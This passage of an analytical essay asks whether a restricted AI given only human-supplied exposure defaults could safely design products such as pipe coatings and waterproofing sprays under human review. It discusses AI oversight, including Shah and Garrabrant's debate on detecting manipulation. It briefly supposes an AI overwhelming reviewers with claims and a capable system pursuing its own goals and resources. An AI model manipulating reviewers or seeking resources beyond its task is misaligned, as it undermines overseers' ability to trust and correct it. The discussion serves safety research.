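A regulator could keep a second scenario secret and use it only for a final check, so that designers can't select for it. Suppose this hidden scenario predicts real exposure as well as the public one does, but makes unrelated errors. The design that scores best out of 1,000 on the public scenario shows a 35-fold improvement there, but typically only a 2.4-fold improvement on the hidden one. The hidden scenario understates the real improvement, which is 5.9-fold, but its result still gives the regulator reason to distrust the 35-fold figure.

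A secret scenario becomes less effective with repeated use, because a company that can resubmit after every failure eventually learns what passes, or passes by luck. A dangerous chemical can likewise pass after enough refinements of its assessment. Secrecy also makes things harder for honest companies, which can't see the assumptions before they submit, whereas they can now see EPA's defaults for new chemicals.

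Varying the test conditions avoids some of this, because the regulator can publish the rules without revealing the exact test. Europe already does this for air pollutants from cars, which inspectors measure on real roads. According to the ICCT's list, the normal temperature range for these tests widened from 0–30 °C to 0–35 °C. A car maker who knows the range still has to build a car that works throughout it. But somebody has to decide what to vary. If the regulator varies the temperature of the tap water but always lets it stand for the same number of hours, a search can still find the coating that does well after exactly that long.

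Using several scenarios at once helps less when they share errors. Suppose the designer picks the best of 1,000 designs by averaging the logarithms of four scenarios' exposure estimates, each of which has a correlation of 0.5 with real exposure. If the four scenarios make unrelated errors, real exposure falls about 15-fold, compared with 5.9-fold for a single scenario, and the average no longer overstates the improvement. If they share most of their errors, so that any two have a correlation of 0.8, real exposure falls only 6.9-fold and the average overstates the improvement 3.9-fold. Four copies of the cold-water test with different daily amounts would therefore be almost no better than one. Adding scenarios also doesn't help with a route that all of them omit, such as breathing in the disinfectant from a humidifier.

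A design also has to do well in all the scenarios at once. The airbag rule requires the same car to pass with dummies of different sizes. But in the two car tests of the changeover, as Transport & Environment describes them, manufacturers stood to gain from a low result in one and a high result in the other.

### Checking with real users

In the example, a small amount of real data lowers exposure more than a much longer search does. If the designer uses the scenario only to narrow 1,000 designs to 10, then measures what the heaviest users of each would actually take in and picks the best, real exposure falls about 19-fold. Searching a million designs with the scenario alone lowers it 14-fold. The ten measurements would have to be accurate, and for a pipe coating they would require ten trials in people's homes, but the designer would also learn the chosen design's real exposure instead of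 inferring it.

A short trial can miss what happens over years, which is a reason to keep measuring after release. The European Environment Agency's latest on-board data covers 9.9 million cars and vans. Without on-board meters, regulators would still rely on drivers' logs and surveys to judge the utility factor.

The gap is taking much longer to correct than it took to measure. The first data came from cars registered in 2021, and the Commission published them in March 2024, but the last planned step of the correction may now be delayed until 2030. EU law also requires the Commission to assess by the end of 2026 whether it could adjust each manufacturer's results from 2030 to stop the gap from growing. Díaz and colleagues think the data would allow this adjustment as early as 2027. With that adjustment, manufacturers would gain little from a car that does well only in the laboratory.

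Fuel use is unusually easy to monitor because every car can carry a meter. There is no such meter for the additive in a kettle, so the nearest equivalent would be to test volunteers' blood or urine year after year. Cars are also eventually replaced, and each new model can follow a corrected rule. But a water company that learns after ten years that its pipe coating releases the additive into hot water has to reline the pipes or dig them up.

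## Whether an AI without human models could rely on defaults

Before the search for a pipe coating began, a person could have asked whether households fill their kettles from the hot tap. A restricted AI wouldn't think of that question, so someone else has to. One way to divide the work is:

1. People write the exposure scenarios. They decide who meets the substance, by which routes, how much and how often, and they record where each number comes from.
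2. They give the AI the numbers as fixed constants, without the surveys or explanations behind them.
3. The AI calculates the exposure that each possible design would cause, and proposes a few designs that stay under the limit.
4. People examine those few for uses and routes that the scenarios leave out, and ask whether the new product would change how anyone behaves.
5. If a design fails, people decide whether to collect data and replace a default, or to have the AI try again.

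The AI never chooses an assumption or argues for changing one. It can report how strongly each number affects the result, because that takes only arithmetic, but people decide which number to check.

### The pipe coating

For the coating, the people in step 1 can combine all the assumed behavior into a single number. The European limit of 300 micrograms per litre already accounts for the 2 litres a day and the 10% share of total exposure, so nobody has to tell the AI about either. It needs the limit, the dimensions of the pipe and how long water stands in it.

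The rest of the calculation needs only chemistry and geometry. A pipe 20 millimetres wide has 0.2 square metres of inner surface for every litre it holds. If a coating releases 1 milligram of additive per square metre during an eight-hour night, the first litre in the morning contains 200 micrograms of additive, and the coating passes. In a water main 100 millimetres wide, the same coating would add only 40 micrograms per litre, because each litre touches less surface.

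In step 4, a reviewer who has come home from vacation to stale tap water notices a problem. EPA's default of 350 days a year assumes that residents are away for 15 days, which lowers their calculated intake by 4%. But while they are away, the water stands in the pipe for all 15 days. If the coating keeps releasing the additive at the same rate, the first litre after the vacation contains 9 milligrams. At 200 micrograms per litre, residents would take more than three weeks to drink that much. (In reality the release would probably slow down as the additive built up in the water.)

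An AI that had the number 350 could not know that the missing days meant an empty house. The reviewers can still correct the mistake by adding a second limit, for water that has stood for 360 hours. They don't need to explain the mistake to the AI, which searches again with one more number.

### A waterproofing spray

The same arrangement works less well for a spray that makes jackets waterproof. Suppose the scenario has someone spraying 20 grams of the product in a room of 20 cubic metres. The product is 1% additive, and a tenth of the additive stays in the air as a fine mist. The air then contains 20 milligrams in 20 cubic metres, or 1 milligram per cubic metre. (The numbers for the spray are invented, like the coating's release rate.)

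The AI proposes a spray with half as much additive, and the calculated concentration falls to 0.5. But if the weaker spray takes three coats instead of one to keep out the rain, the user breathes 1.5. Another design removes an unpleasant smell, so people who used to spray their jackets on the balcony may now do it in the bathroom with the door closed.

For both products,

exposure = release per use × amount of use

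and the default fixes the amount of use. Nobody drinks more water because the pipe has a different lining, so the coating with the lowest release also gives the lowest exposure. (A lining that spoiled the taste would be an exception.) With the spray, the amount of use depends on the design. A change that halves the release and triples the use makes exposure worse, even though the calculation shows an improvement.

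The reviewers could assume three coats in a closed bathroom of 5 cubic metres, which gives 12 milligrams per cubic metre for the original product. This would cover people who use a lot of spray in a small space, but not someone who sprays the inside of a tent and then sleeps in it, just as assumptions about cleaning a humidifier didn't cover breathing the disinfectant. The ways people are exposed to tap water are fairly easy to list, since they drink it, cook with it and wash in it. Exposures to a spray are harder to list because people can use it anywhere.

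### Whether a few numbers are enough

The argument for relying on defaults has three premises: that defaults contain enough information about people to protect them, that this information is too limited to help an AI manipulate anyone, and that people can supply whatever is missing.

In a reply to Kumar and Garrabrant, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that a system could be very useful with so little information. An AI could behave in an enormous number of ways, and people want only a few of them. Each bit of information about what people want halves the number of possibilities, so 20 bits would narrow a million down to about one. Shah argued that the most useful systems will be those that receive the most bits and interpret them correctly. But a system that knows in detail what people want also understands people well, which the restriction is supposed to prevent. A system with fewer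 bits would avoid that danger but be less useful.

Written requirements can narrow the choice of coating considerably. Suppose the AI can make a million coatings and one in ten meets the exposure limit. The limit then supplies log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information and leaves 100,000 coatings. Some of these turn the water brown, and others crack in winter or cost too much. If people write four more tests, and each independently lets through one coating in ten, ten coatings remain. The five tests together supply about 17 bits, and the AI can apply them without knowing why people dislike brown water.

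This works because engineers can name what they want from a pipe and measure it. Tests are much harder to write for how a jacket should feel after spraying, or for what would make a city's public transport pleasant. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that explicit specifications usually leave out things people care about, which is one reason researchers have tried to build systems that work out the specification themselves.

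Shah worried that a rule strong enough to stop an AI from ever causing a catastrophe would probably stop it from doing anything. An exposure limit alone has a similar flaw, because the surest way to meet it is to leave the pipe uncoated. People also have to specify that the coating must prevent corrosion.

His objection is mainly about usefulness, but an AI can have enough information to be useful and still have too little to protect people. The figure of 350 days contains only a few bits of information, and a more precise figure wouldn't have revealed the stale water, which the reviewer found by knowing what the number stood for. Defaults are therefore enough only when the assumed behavior affects exposure in the way the equation describes, and the AI can't check whether it does.

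Shah also doubted that developers would accept a less useful system unless they had agreed to do so worldwide or one of them was far ahead. That is a serious obstacle to restricting AI in general, but it matters less for pipe coatings, because a regulator already decides which materials companies may sell and could favor designs that are easier to audit. Shah thought it worthwhile to steer AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

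### What the numbers reveal

A default is behavioral data that someone has reduced to a number, so an AI that receives one learns something about people. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even tasks that seem unrelated to people reveal something about them. A collection of puzzles contains clues about whoever designed it, and a request for a transit system shows that its future users need to travel.

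The leak from a table of defaults is small. If each of EPA's seven drinking-water values could have been any of a hundred equally likely numbers, the table contains at most

7 × log₂ 100 ≈ 46 bits

Written English carries roughly one bit per letter, so the table holds about as much information as a sentence of nine or ten words. An AI could infer from it that people have one of two body sizes, live for about 70 years and spend two weeks a year away from home, but it would be hard to deceive a toxicologist with only those facts.

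The reviewers' answers could reveal more than the table does. A pass-or-fail verdict contains at most one bit, but a thousand verdicts could contain over twenty times as much information as the table, and it would be about the reviewers' judgment instead of people's water use. A 200-word explanation of why a design failed could contain about as much as all thousand verdicts. These are upper limits, and information about chemistry doesn't help anyone manipulate a person. Still, the people running the arrangement should worry more about the reviewers' comments than about the 2-litre default.

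They can limit this leak by having a laboratory reject most candidates. If measurements of release rule out 990 of 1,000 coatings, those results describe the coatings. If reviewers then give only yes-or-no answers on the remaining ten, they reveal at most ten bits. However, these answers give the AI little help in correcting a design that people rejected for a good reason.

### Persuading people with facts alone

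An AI may not need much psychology to influence a reviewer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared current AI models from four companies with human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. The AI shifted people's views on British policy questions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did. In another experiment, it increased charity donations over a neutral conversation by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

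Developers trained these models on human writing, so the results show what systems with extensive knowledge of people can do. But the researchers traced most of the advantage to how much information the AI gave. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When they limited its replies to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and listeners were poor at telling which claims were false.

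Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to persuade with information, which may explain part of this pattern. They didn't test how well it understood its listeners or study a restricted AI, which might argue much less fluently. But a system that knew only chemistry could still overwhelm a reviewer with chemical claims. Withholding human models wouldn't prevent this, so the reviewers would also have to limit what the AI may submit, for example to a formula, a table of predicted release and one page of reasons.

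The effect on people's views fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over a median of ten months, but the reviewers might approve a coating the same week, before the effect had faded.

### Two views of oversight

Garrabrant and Shah discussed human models again in February 2021. Garrabrant now thought the strongest reason to avoid them was one not given in the original essay, that avoiding them would make it easier for overseers to tell when something was wrong. He thought that with twenty years of effort, people might learn to distinguish a system that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about humans. He saw no hope of distinguishing a very capable system that models people for a legitimate purpose from one that models them to manipulate them. If developers forbid all thinking about people, they only need to make the first distinction.

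Shah agreed that the second kind of system is harder to oversee, but he was more optimistic that people could do it. He thought the task mostly determines how much a system learns about people, so a physics system might learn little even if humans trained it. Garrabrant replied that the trainers also matter if they judge the system's reasoning as well as its answers, because their judgments contain information about themselves. Shah accepted this and guessed, with a number he admitted he had made up, that such feedback might increase a physics system's information about humans tenfold. He thought it would add almost nothing to what a sales or marketing system already has to learn for its task.

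Without that feedback, a system may reason in ways people don't understand because nobody has corrected it. Shah was also more afraid of science-only systems that were more capable. If such a system had goals of its own, it might seek more resources, study the world outside its task and learn about humans very quickly. He thought plans that keep humans involved in training were far more likely to succeed. Garrabrant didn't claim to know which risk was greater, and wanted researchers to examine both because they are so different.

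For the pipe coating, the trainers could avoid much of this dilemma. A laboratory can score each coating by what it releases, so the AI can learn from results that contain almost no information about its overseers. Strange reasoning also matters less for outcomes that someone measures. For a spray, the AI would need feedback about how people use it, and that information comes from people.

The defaults complicate Garrabrant's test slightly. Inspectors can't demand that the system contain no information about humans, because the 2-litre default is itself information about humans. They would have to look for predictions about people that go beyond the supplied table. Garrabrant suggested checking for something like mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. He said this wasn't quite the right measure, and that nobody had yet invented the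 concept he wanted.

### Whether people can supply the rest

The arrangement leaves the hardest questions about behavior to humans, whose record is mixed. British scientists found the laverbread eaters, while Korean officials missed the humidifier disinfectant. The results differed mainly because the British kept monitoring after the discharges began, whereas the Korean ministry didn't follow the substance after reviewing it. How well either group understood people had little to do with the difference.

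Reviewers' time is also limited. If a reviewer needs a day to think through the possible uses of one design, a thousand designs would take about four working years. The AI should therefore propose only a few, though a shortlist from a long search needs especially careful review.

Reviewers could save time by asking an ordinary language model how people might use a spray, and it would probably list the tent. This breaks Kumar and Garrabrant's condition that only humans or systems without human models should turn a useful task into one that doesn't depend on people. But the damage would be limited if the language model were given only a description of the product and never the competing designs. The reviewers would turn its suggestions into numbers, and the AI that designs the spray would still have no access to the suggestions. The remaining danger is that the reviewers might stop thinking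 of uses themselves, and would then probably miss any use the language model left out.

### Removing knowledge of people from a model

All of this assumes that developers can build a restricted AI. Recent research shows that they can keep some kinds of knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch after removing documents about biology that might help someone build a weapon. The models were small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. The filtered models knew much less about the withheld subject, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material.

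A restricted AI would also have to use facts about people that it hadn't learned in training. To test the equivalent for biology, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of research papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. This suggests that a model can work with a default it never saw in training, which is encouraging for step 2 of the arrangement. The researchers propose using this property by giving a model access to a database of sensitive knowledge only when it serves trusted users.

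The same result also means that filtering wouldn't stop the AI from using knowledge about people that an engineer supplies in the prompt, for example by pasting in customer complaints. O'Brien and colleagues blocked this kind of use with circuit breaking, a technique that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. But if developers applied it to human behavior, the AI might no longer be able to use the defaults either.

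In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medicine from a model's training data while keeping biology, by filtering individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model scored about as well as random guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. On medical text, it was only as good as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering worked better for larger models, up to the 1.8 billion parameters they tested, but they warn that much larger models might still learn a forbidden subject from a few passages that slip through, or from a few examples in the prompt.

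The filtered model lost a little ability in biology, the subject closest to medicine, and none in more distant subjects. A restricted AI would also have borderline subjects, such as toxicology and physiology, which it would need to design a safe coating. But Rathi and Radford found that they could easily train their model to refuse medical questions, apparently because it could distinguish unfamiliar material from familiar material. A restricted AI might likewise learn to recognize that a task involves human behavior and pass it to a reviewer.

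Human behavior is much harder to filter out than medicine or weapons. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but works poorly for general tendencies such as toxic language. Some knowledge of people is precise, like the results of a diet survey, but such knowledge is also spread through almost everything people write. Even a chemistry textbook shows what its author expects students to misunderstand. A filter that removed every trace of such knowledge would leave very little text.

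Developers could instead train a model on synthetic text. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) describes a dataset of 191 billion tokens (pieces of text), all of it synthetic teaching material on science, engineering and mathematics. Its makers wanted to improve reasoning in small models and did not try to exclude information about people, so the explanations may still contain a good deal about how students think. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes some models trained only on synthetic mathematics, the largest with about 3 billion parameters. The paper states that these models can do nothing outside their narrow domain but doesn't report a test of this. Such a model probably knows almost nothing about people, but it also couldn't design a coating.

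None of these studies tested a restricted AI with exposure defaults, so the case for the arrangement still rests on argument. Researchers could test it by training two models on the same chemistry, one with and one without text about people, and giving both the same defaults. They could then compare the models' designs for products whose real exposure can be measured. They could also hide flawed designs among the good ones and see whether reviewers caught more flaws when the restricted model had written the supporting reasons. If reviewers didn't, the restriction would have made the AI less useful without making it easier to audit.

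### Conditions for relying on defaults

Whether a restricted AI can rely on defaults depends on the product as well as the AI. The table applies six conditions to the coating and the spray.

| Condition | Pipe coating | Waterproofing spray |
|---|---|---|
| People can list every important route | Mostly | No, owners can spray anything anywhere |
| They know which direction is safe | Yes, less additive in the water | Only if a weaker spray doesn't lead to more use |
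| They know who has the highest exposure | Partly, from surveys of water intake | Only if someone looks for heavy users |
| The product doesn't change behavior | Yes, unless the water tastes or looks odd | No |
| The AI searches only a little, or reviewers check its choice with scenarios it hasn't seen | Depends on the company | Depends on the company |
| People measure exposure after release and can act on it | Easy to measure, slow to fix | Hard to measure, quick to withdraw |

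The first two conditions have to hold before anyone chooses a default value, because a larger value can't make up for the failure of either. If one fails, people need to rewrite the scenario or study how the product is actually used, and a restricted AI can't do either.

The next three conditions allow some compromise. Reviewers can demand a larger margin if they aren't sure they have found the heaviest users, if the AI has compared thousands of designs, or if behavior changes a little. The margin is still a guess until someone measures real exposure, so compromising on these three makes the last condition more important.

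The company could line a single street with the coating first and sample the taps for a year, including the hot taps and the first litre drawn after a vacation. If the additive stays below the limit, the company can line the next street.
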